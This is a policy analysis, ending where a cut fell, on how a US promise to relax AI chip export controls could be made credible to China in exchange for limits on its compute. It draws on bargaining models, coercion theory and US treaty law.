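# Making US Relief from AI Chip Export Controls Durable in a Compute Agreement with China

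## The exchange of chips for compute limits, and why the US promise is in doubt

Companies train and run AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips. The amount of calculation a company or country can do with its chips is its computing power, or "compute", which strongly affects how capable a model it can build and how many people can use that model. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls, which forbid shipping listed goods to listed places without official permission, to keep the best AI chips out of China.

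An agreement between the two countries could make use of this. China would accept a limit on its AI computing power and inspections to verify it, and the United States would permit sales of chips that its controls now block. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. One obstacle among many is that a US administration can withdraw its permission about as easily as it gives it, so China would have reason to doubt that the permission would last.

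### How the United States controls chip sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A BIS rule names a class of goods and a set of destinations, and exporters then need a licence to ship those goods there. The rule also sets out how officials should treat licence applications. Under a presumption of denial they reject nearly all of them, under a presumption of approval they grant nearly all, and under case-by-case review they weigh each one.

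*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes how the Commerce Department can set the number of chips an export licence covers, its expiry date and any other condition it chooses. The State, Energy and Defense departments have a say in approvals. Officials can revoke a licence "with the stroke of a pen".

BIS can also impose restrictions quickly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip with a letter to the company, and no published rule had followed by that July, according to Rhodium Group's research note *Back to the Future*. BIS can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comments are collected. It filed one on 16 November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' use of US chips in data centres outside China, and the rule was in force three days later, according to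 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

That rule shows how far BIS can go without Congress. BIS had earlier advised companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had urged Congress to pass a law extending its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, infers that BIS thought it needed the law. Congress did not pass it, and BIS issued the rule anyway. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split among agencies. So US chip policy can depend on which department prevails in a dispute within a single administration.

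### A concrete agreement to test

Suppose the United States and China sign the following deal. China declares every AI data centre above a certain size and accepts a ceiling on their total computing power. Inspectors check the count. In return, the United States lets Chinese companies buy up to 500,000 AI chips a year, each no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. Chips sold under the deal count towards the ceiling. The chip model and quantity are illustrative, and the deal leaves open whether the United States accepts a ceiling of its own.

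Phillips-Robins argues that the number of chips matters more than the type. Developers now train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and they need more for research and for serving customers. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year if nothing stopped it. The institute estimates that the US lead in installed AI compute would then shrink from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. A few hundred thousand chips would leave most of the lead in place. Both governments would therefore bargain hard over the number of chips, and a later US administration could quietly cut it.

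US regulation already has something like this. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include checks on buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and a cap that limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the company ships to US customers for domestic use. But China would want a number it could plan on, and this cap moves with US sales and is only the most that BIS might license.

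The fullest published model for the Chinese side of the exchange is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. The draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the output of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. Any cluster above 16 units, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of these clusters with their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements then show what the chips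 are doing.

The draft also limits the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance reporting and written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for its V3 model, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The illustrative deal above borrows their declarations, unit of account and inspections, but leaves out the ban on frontier training and the restrictions on AI research.

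The draft offers China fairly little on export controls. Sales of AI chips between member countries have a presumption of approval, and a new technical body tracks them. Sales of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption and need the consent of both the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat the two differently because chips last a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after that country leaves the treaty.

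A presumption is weaker than it looks here, because the draft sets no quantity of chips that the United States must allow. The technical body authorises every transfer, and Washington and Beijing can each veto its decisions. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters, but the United States could stay in and approve fewer chips without facing either requirement. China could file a complaint with the treaty's executive council, but the council initially consists of the two countries and decides by consensus, so a finding against the United States would seem to need American agreement. The gap is understandable, since Scher and colleagues were designing a treaty to stop superintelligence and put their effort into verification, but it would still have to be filled.

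### What the two governments have agreed so far

US-China diplomacy is still far from any of this. After a summit in September 2026 between President Donald Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and meet next by November, and that the two sides would open a channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

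Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's description.

Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen understanding includes a compute limit or any chip relief, meaning US permission for China to buy chips that the controls would otherwise block. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, in the same interview, Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition over AI and spoke of tightening Chinese access to chips. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position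 seems hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in US data centres, though he might find a compute limit on China alone more acceptable.

### Chip policy since 2025

The Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls, in April 2025 and let sales resume in July. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some shipments followed, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from the H200's product generation in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia stopped these shipments in mid-November, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI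 chip shipments despite US approval*. In the same week BIS introduced a rule requiring a licence when an overseas data centre gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of processing performance, the output of about 760 H100s. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

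Washington did not cause all of these swings. Nvidia gave no reason for halting shipments. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China as it builds up its own chip industry. Chips need Beijing's permission as well as a US licence to reach Chinese data centres, and for much of 2026 Beijing's permission was probably harder to get.

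If Beijing does not want H200s, a promise to sell them would win little restraint, and the United States would have to offer better chips or something else. Doubts about US supply may partly explain China's reluctance. Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that Chinese companies would take the H20 and still invest in chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because they had learned from recent experience to hedge against another American crackdown. Demand for computing power persists, however. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

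None of the American decisions were a response to China breaking a promise about compute, because China had made no such promise. The United States sent the H20 letter on the day it raised tariffs on China to 125%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later linked the reversal to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Phillips-Robins could find nothing that Trump had obtained in return for allowing H200 sales. The pressure for tighter controls in November 2026 came partly from spying allegations surrounding Nvidia. A Chinese official reading this history would conclude that chip sales depend on tariffs, minerals, lobbying and scandal, and would question whether a compute agreement would be any different.

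### The commitment problem

Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. One side would gain by making a promise today, but it will be able to break that promise later and may have a motive to do so. The other side recognizes this risk, so it refuses the bargain or demands more in return.

Timing makes the problem worse for China, because it would make much of its contribution early and permanently. Once it has told the United States where its large AI data centres are and what they contain, it cannot take the information back. American relief would arrive over years, as licences and shipments, and could stop at any point. The president who signed might change his mind, and a successor will take office in January 2029. Congress could also step in. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues describe a push by members of both parties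 to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill.

The United States cannot fix this by giving up the power to stop sales, because it needs that power in case China cheats. The reason for stopping sales therefore matters. Withdrawal for cause means ending the relief because China has broken the compute limit or blocked its verification, for example if inspectors find an undeclared data centre with 50,000 chips. Withdrawal without cause means ending the relief while China is complying, as the United States did to Iran when it left the 2015 nuclear agreement (the JCPOA) in 2018.

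Some cases will be harder to classify. The United States might cut off chips over a cyberattack, a trade dispute or a crisis around Taiwan, and many Americans would think it justified. Under a compute agreement this would still be withdrawal without cause, because China would have kept its promise. Phillips-Robins recommended in 2025 that the administration license chips in small lots and hold back each approval until Beijing made progress on other US goals, such as rare-earth shipments. That is a sensible way to use an unconditional concession, but it would ruin a compute agreement, because China could honour the limit in full and still lose the chips. China would also lose its chips if US officials sincerely but wrongly believed it had cheated.

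A threat to cut off chips to a country that cheats works only with an assurance that a country that complies will not be cut off. China's reason to comply is the difference between its prospects if it cheats and if it complies. If Beijing comes to think that the chips will probably stop within a few years whatever it does, the threat loses most of its force, and hiding a data centre starts to look prudent.

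A commitment device makes a promise difficult to break or penalizes whoever breaks it. Some devices make US withdrawal less likely. A statute, for example, could take the decision away from officials who can now revoke a licence in a day. Others reduce the harm that withdrawal does to China. A reserve of chips would do this, but it would protect China even if the United States withdrew because China had cheated. A third kind makes withdrawal more damaging to the United States, through lost sales, a worse reputation, or Chinese obligations that lapse at the same time. This would also penalize the United States for withdrawing in response to cheating, unless the agreement includes a way to distinguish that from withdrawing while China is complying.

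## How the risk of withdrawal lowers the value of relief

How much China would give for chip relief depends partly on how long it expects the relief to last. A small model illustrates how fast the value of relief falls as withdrawal becomes more likely. Its numbers are invented and only show how the parts of the model relate to each other.

### A model of China's choice

Chip relief brings China a benefit b each year, and the compute limit makes it forgo research and services worth c a year. Each year there is a probability h that the United States ends the relief although China is complying. This withdrawal risk includes false alarms as well as political decisions. If the relief ends, China drops the limit, so b and c both stop. China then suffers a one-off loss K, because its companies have to replace the data centres and software they have built around US chips. China discounts the future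 at a rate r, so a gain next year counts for slightly less than the same gain now.

Let V be what the deal is worth to China, with zero meaning no deal. By the end of a year China has gained b − c. With probability h it then loses K and the deal is over, and with probability 1 − h it starts another year with a deal still worth V. Discounting by one year gives

V = (b − c − hK + (1 − h)V) / (1 + r)

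and solving for V gives

V = (b − c − hK) / (r + h)

The risk of withdrawal lowers the value of relief in two ways. The hK in the numerator is the loss China should expect each year, and the h in the denominator acts as extra discounting because China can count on fewer years of benefit.

Let b = 10, c = 6, K = 20 and r = 10%. With no withdrawal risk, China gains 4 a year forever, worth 40. If the annual withdrawal risk h is 10%, the relief lasts ten years on average and the deal is worth 10. At h = 20%, it lasts five years on average and the deal is worth nothing. Above 20%, China should refuse, even though it would gain in every year that the deal survived. The deal's value falls fastest at low levels of risk, and a risk of only 5% halves it. The table also shows results for smaller values of K.

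| Withdrawal risk a year (h) | Value if K = 20 | Value if K = 10 | Value if K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 30% | −5 | 2.5 | 10 |

China breaks even when hK equals b − c. The discount rate does not affect this condition, so a patient government and an impatient one would refuse the deal at the same point. Because only the product of h and K matters there, lowering h and lowering K are substitutes, and the more a deal does of one, the less it gains from the other. Cutting K from 20 to 10 is worth 5 to China at h = 10%, 3.3 at h = 5%, and nothing at h = 0. If a statute made withdrawal very unlikely, China would gain little from a reserve of chips.

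Lowering h and lowering K are not perfectly interchangeable, though, because a lower h also prolongs the benefits. Starting from h = 10% and K = 20, halving h raises the deal's value to 20, while halving K raises it only to 15. Even if China had no dependence at all, it would lose two thirds of the deal's value at a 20% risk of withdrawal.

The United States could also compensate China for the risk instead of reducing it. For the deal to be worth 40 at h = 10%, China's net gain would have to rise from 4 to 10 a year, through more or better chips or a looser limit. So it is in Washington's own interest to make its promise believable, since China would agree to less restraint for the same number of chips if it doubted the promise.

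The model treats b and c as fixed, but the two governments would bargain over both. China cannot know b in advance, because US chips will be worth less to it if Chinese chips improve. The limit itself might also benefit China. If Beijing thinks very large training runs are dangerous, or if the United States accepts a ceiling too, c could be much smaller. With c = 2, China would tolerate a withdrawal risk of up to 40%, though it would also lose those benefits if the withdrawal ended the limit.

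Treating h and K as constant is also a simplification. The withdrawal risk probably jumps when a new president takes office. K starts near zero and grows as Chinese companies install US chips, so the early years are safer for China than the formula implies. That may tempt Beijing to sign, buy chips for a while and stop before it depends on them.

### What each side keeps when the deal ends

The highest risk China could accept, 20%, depends heavily on the assumption that China is free of the limit as soon as relief ends. If China had to keep bearing the cost c forever, perhaps because it had dismantled factories, those future costs would be worth 60 today, on top of the 20 for K, and the highest risk it could accept would fall to 5%. China would therefore want a limit it can drop quickly, such as a cap on the size of training runs. Beijing could expel the inspectors and start a larger run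 the next day, if it had the chips. Recovery would take much longer if the limit had kept China from building data centres.

The United States cannot recall the chips it has delivered, but they become outdated as newer chips do more work for the same electricity. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Under the illustrative deal of 500,000 chips a year, if each chip stays useful for four years, China would have 2 million useful chips after four years. If deliveries then stopped, it would have 1.5 million a year later and 1 million after two years.

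This slow decline gives China some time to find replacements, whether it has complied or cheated. Beijing could break the ceiling immediately, using chips that the United States had sold it, while the American penalty would take years to have much effect. In this respect, the United States is therefore more exposed in the first years, and the exposure shifts to China as its stock ages and its reliance grows.

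Reliance grows partly because imports slow China's own chip industry. When Chinese companies order H200s, Huawei loses those orders and the chance to learn from filling them. According to Financial Express, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used this reasoning to argue for sales, saying that keeping US chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. The same logic gives Beijing a reason to buy fewer US chips.

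Beijing seems to be buying fewer chips than it could. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that US licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Republic World attributes China's import restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on US technology. In the model's terms, China is giving up some of b to keep K low. It might do this because it expects the supply to stop, or because it wants a domestic chip industry anyway, so the restrictions are poor evidence of how high Beijing thinks h is.

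*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a political scientist's study of why threats between states fail, gives an older example of how one state can exploit another's dependence on trade. The Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to rely on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used this leverage to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

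In the model, with no withdrawal risk, China would sign an agreement whose limit costs it up to 10 a year, because the chips are worth that much to it. Once it depends on the chips, leaving would also impose a one-time cost of 20, equivalent to 2 a year forever at a 10% discount rate, so it would tolerate a limit costing up to 12 a year. The United States could then tighten the limit or ask for something unrelated, and China would go along at a loss. A promise never to cut off the chips would not fully protect China if the terms could get worse.

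Fearon gave a general account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which showed that two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting. His model has a rising state and a declining one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they divide something worth 1 a year, that a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff this year, and that a war would cost the declining state 2. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

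If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of everything, worth 7, less the cost of 2, which leaves 5. If it waits, the rising state can offer it the whole prize this year, but from next year the rising state will demand as much as it can get without a war, leaving the declining state 0.1 a year. Waiting is worth 1.9 in total, so the declining state fights. No offer can stop it, because the rising state cannot promise to forgo the strength it is about to have.

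Fearon extended the argument to bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Whoever gives up such territory is less able to resist the next demand. Powell (2006) traced all of Fearon's commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. Both were explaining wars, whereas in the chip case China can simply decline to sign. But in either case, a mutually profitable deal can fail without anyone being greedy or misinformed. Fearon also noted that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because that removes the other side's reason to attack. Similarly, the United States might gain by limiting its own freedom to cut off chips.

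### Why the threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated why a threat needs an assurance in *The Art of Commitment* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" stops someone only if he believes that standing still will keep him safe.

In the model, withdrawal risk weakens the American threat to punish cheating. If China loses its chips for cheating, it forfeits the remaining value of the deal and also bears K, for a total loss of 60 with no withdrawal risk, 30 at h = 10% and 20 at h = 20%. If hiding a data centre gained China 5 a year and inspectors had a 10% chance each year of finding it, the expected penalty with no withdrawal risk would be 6 a year, so hiding it would leave China worse off. At h = 10% the expected penalty would be only 3 a year, so hiding it would leave China better off. The United States would be just as ready to punish cheating in both cases, but China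 would have less to lose at h = 10%.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. The assurance behind a deterrent threat becomes more credible over time, as the other side holds back and is not attacked. The assurance behind a compellent threat is harder to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word. A compute agreement would begin with compellence, since China would have to act first. Later it would look more like deterrence, because China would mainly have to refrain from building, and each year's shipments would confirm the assurance. The assurance would therefore probably be hardest to make credible in the first years.

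Punishment usually hurts the punisher too (here, through lost chip sales). Pauly argues that scholars have therefore often taken it for granted that a government won't punish a country that has done what it asked. He finds several ways in which this assurance fails. A government often has many demands and only a few punishments, so a target that gives in on one demand may still be punished over another. Schelling had noticed this with his own children. After one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," his vague threats of anger stopped working on another.

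China might fear something close to what happened to Iran in 2023. That August, the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money moved to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Then Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any of it. China could similarly comply with a compute agreement and then lose access to chips after a crisis over Taiwan.

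Other people inside the sanctioning country can also break its promise of relief. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to separate its demands over South Africa's nuclear programme from the campaign against apartheid, until Congress passed broad sanctions over apartheid. Pauly concludes from South African records that the country's leaders did not expect relief for giving way on the nuclear issue alone. Congress could undercut a compute agreement in the same way.

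A concession can also reveal something that provokes further punishment. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes but admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. Similarly, if China's register of data centres showed far more computing power than US intelligence had estimated, Congress might demand a lower ceiling or an end to sales.

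Pauly's remedy is for the threatening side to first show how much it knows, as the United States and Britain did with Libya before Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Washington could show Beijing its list of suspected sites, although that might reveal how it found them. Beijing would also remember that US and British air power helped to overthrow Qaddafi eight years after the deal.

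### Does greater power to coerce weaken assurances?

Pauly argues more broadly that a government undermines its assurances by making its threats stronger, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A state powerful enough to carry out its threats easily can also easily keep punishing a country that has complied. He notes that US threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Those rates are consistent with his claim but are weak evidence for it, because governments tend to threaten rivals with whom they have many disputes, and such rivals are harder to coerce for other reasons too.

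Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro ran a more direct test in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US citizens about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will pressure US forces in the East China Sea.

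The researchers randomly varied two facts that respondents read: whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier island settlement with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act against US forces if Washington refused, which measures the threat, and if Washington gave in, which measures the assurance. They also chose how firmly the United States should resist.

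Chinese superiority lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised belief in the threat by about 0.4. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Greater power weakened the assurance, but the effect was small, and on its own explained less than 1% of the variation in respondents' answers. Power strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance, and a stronger China faced less resistance overall. Cebul and colleagues warn that this balance may not hold elsewhere. Their typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more convincing. They suggest that where a threat is already convincing, extra power might add little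 to it and still weaken the assurance.

US chip controls look like that second case. After four years of them, Chinese officials already know that Washington can withhold its best chips. Washington's November rule on remote access may be an example of extra power doing harm. The rule closes a way around the controls, which would make a future cut-off hurt more, and it took effect within three days, which made a cut-off look easier. In the model, that raises both K and h. This is an extrapolation, since Cebul and colleagues did not test a strong threat directly, and they asked members of the American public about islands and warships. Chinese officials weighing a chip contract might react differently. The researchers expect the effects to run in the same direction among officials, who tend to think further ahead than the public, and they found similar results in a part of their sample that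 more closely resembled policymakers.

Strong threats can also work with weak assurances. In Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them, while threats are useful much more widely. Pauly himself reports that Iran cut back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the US invasion of Iraq, without any attempt to reassure it. But Iran gave up only part of the work and moved the rest underground. That is a bad precedent for a compute limit, which is worth little to the United States if China hides the compute it keeps.

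The result on restraint is more useful for designing an agreement because it suggests that a government can strengthen its assurance without weakening its threat. The United States could keep its full power to punish China for a hidden data centre while giving up the power to stop chip exports over tariffs or Taiwan. In the invented example, cutting h from 10% to zero doubles what China would lose by being caught.

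Restraint takes years to demonstrate, however. Cebul and colleagues add that some reputations belong to a leader rather than the country, and they give Trump's reputation for volatility as a possible example. A compute agreement would start with no record, so at first China would have to rely on whatever legal obstacles made it harder for a president to stop chip exports.

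## Treaty, congressional approval or executive agreement: what each form binds

A US president can make a compute agreement with China in any of four legal forms, which differ mainly in whose consent they require. American practice only partly supports the idea that an agreement with more consent behind it is harder to abandon.

Under US law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 vote. A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary majority in each house. Congress can approve the finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), or authorise a class of agreements in advance. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers. A political commitment is a promise that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one. During the negotiations, 47 Republican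 senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it.

| Form | Who must consent | In international law | Effect on US export rules | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of voting senators | Binding | Usually none until BIS or Congress acts | In practice the president |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority of each house | Binding | The approving statute can change the rules | Probably the president, but the statute can outlast his exit |
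| Sole executive agreement | President | Binding | President directs BIS within existing statutes | President |
| Political commitment | President | Not binding | President directs BIS within existing statutes | President |

Presidents rarely make treaties now. Julian Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, counts 524 executive agreements from Barack Obama's first term, while the Senate approved only 19 treaties in his eight years in office.

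### What changes in law

International law makes a treaty, a congressional-executive agreement and a sole executive agreement equally binding, as Nyarko explains. China would have the same legal complaint if Washington broke an agreement made by a president alone as if it broke one approved by the Senate. A serious breach by one side also entitles the other to suspend its own obligations, so China could lawfully drop the compute limit if the United States cut off chips without cause, though it could drop a political commitment just as quickly. Whatever the form, no international court could order the United States to license chips unless both governments had accepted its authority.

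Domestic law matters more than international law here, because American exporters follow BIS rules. US courts apply self-executing treaties as law without further legislation. Other treaties bind the country internationally but do not change domestic law. A promise to license chips in future years would probably not be self-executing, since officials would have to act to carry it out. The Senate could therefore approve the agreement unanimously without changing any export rule. BIS already has the power to grant the relief, so shipments could start soon after ratification. BIS could also reverse its rule later while the treaty remained in force.

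If a later statute contradicts a treaty, even a self-executing one, US courts apply the statute. This happened to an 1880 treaty with China, which allowed Chinese labourers already living in the United States to leave and return freely. In October 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates that guaranteed their return. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for about 12 years, was at sea with his certificate when the law passed, and officials refused to let him land. In 1889 the Supreme Court accepted that the law contradicted the treaty but still upheld the law.

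A future Congress could end chip relief in the same way, whatever majority had approved it. The United States would then be breaking an international commitment, but Nvidia would still have to obey the statute. The president could veto the bill, though that is harder when Congress attaches it to the annual defence budget.

A sole executive agreement cannot override a statute, so a president acting alone can offer only what existing law lets BIS permit. That is enough for the illustrative deal today, but it probably would not be if the United States accepted a ceiling on its own compute. A president has no clear power to cap what private companies build, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids the executive to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or further legislation. Whether AI data centres count as armaments is unsettled,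 but senators would surely raise the question.

### How presidents leave treaties

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but has no procedure for ending one. Congress ended the first American alliance, with France, by statute in 1798. Through the nineteenth century it passed resolutions that authorised or ordered presidents to end treaties, as Broeg recounts in *Leaving the Twilight Zone*, a law review article. Later presidents increasingly ended treaties without Congress.

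In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty without congressional approval. President Jimmy Carter had given notice to end the US defence treaty with Taiwan. Beijing had demanded this as a condition of diplomatic relations. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in Goldwater v. Carter the Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought it a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter.

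Presidents have since ended dozens of treaties on their own, usually without constitutional controversy, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that there could "no longer be serious doubt" about a president's power to end a treaty in accordance with its terms.

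The closest precedents for a compute agreement come from arms control, where George W. Bush and Trump left three treaties without asking the Senate. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, in 2002, 30 years after the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had eliminated a class of missiles, in 2019. *Rejoining Treaties* records that he announced the decision in October 2018, together with exits from two other treaties. In 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory.

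The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, so that exit resembles withdrawal for cause. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted missile defences against other countries. He did not claim that Russia had broken the treaty, and Russian compliance could not have saved it. Beijing would worry about a repeat of the ABM case.

The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years before a president withdrew from it, the INF Treaty 31 and Open Skies almost 19. A chip agreement that lasted 19 years would outlast several generations of chips. But the arms treaties mainly required governments to refrain from doing things, whereas chip relief requires US officials to issue new licences every year. They could reduce or end the relief by issuing fewer licences or none, without withdrawing from the agreement.

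Trump's withdrawal from the UN climate convention in 2026 shows how little protection a large Senate majority gives a treaty. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and Trump decided to leave without consulting it, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Article 25 lets any member withdraw a year after written notice, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains. The UN has received the notice, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*, so as of early December 2026 the United States is still legally a member. However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Trump's memorandum of 7 January described withdrawal as ceasing to take part in or fund the bodies concerned, and an administration can do that without waiting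 a year.

The United States has reversed course even more often on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which never went to the Senate. Obama joined in 2016, Trump's first exit took effect in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump's second exit took effect in January 2026, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). US membership in the older UN climate convention, which the Senate approved, will have lasted nearly 33 years. This is limited evidence that treaties last longer, because the convention demanded little of American industry, while the Paris Agreement became part of a partisan fight over energy. Chip relief would probably be contentious too.

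Some scholars deny that presidents have a general power to leave international agreements on their own. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes a "mirror principle" that leaving an agreement should normally require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. By that standard, Trump could not have left the climate convention without Congress. China would be unwise to rely on this principle while presidents act otherwise and courts decline to stop them.

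### Are agreements approved by both houses more reliable?

Oona Hathaway (2008) argued in *Treaties' End* that the United States should replace nearly all treaties with congressional-executive agreements. She thought other countries could rely on them more, partly because a treaty that is not self-executing needs a second vote, in both houses, before it changes domestic law. A president can ratify the treaty and then lose that vote or never seek it. With a congressional-executive agreement, the law that approves the deal can also put it into effect. This is an advantage for chip relief, since the same law could order BIS to grant the licences.

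Hathaway also argued that a president would find it harder to withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement without Congress. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, disagrees, seeing no persuasive reason to let presidents end treaties but not these agreements. The agreements usually contain withdrawal clauses like those in treaties. Congress has never indicated that presidents have less power to use them, and its trade laws seem to accept that presidents may do so. An earlier reply to Hathaway, *Reflections on Treaties' End* (Opinio Juris, 2008), doubted that either advantage was unique to congressional-executive agreements, because a treaty might secure the same commitments just as easily.

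Bradley probably has the stronger argument about leaving the agreement itself, but a president who leaves does not repeal the statute that Congress passed to carry it out. If that statute orders BIS to license chips, BIS must keep doing so until Congress repeals the statute or it lapses under its own terms. Congress put such terms in the NAFTA law, whose main provisions would stop applying to a country that left the pact. A similar clause in a chip statute would let the president end the licensing requirement by withdrawing from the agreement.

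Nyarko studied the question using the 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and that appeared in the State Department's register, *Treaties in Force*. He recorded when, if ever, each one dropped out of the register, then used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still in force would end in the following year. This method can include agreements that had not ended when the data stopped. The estimated chance resembles the withdrawal risk h in the model of China's choice, except that it counts endings of every kind.

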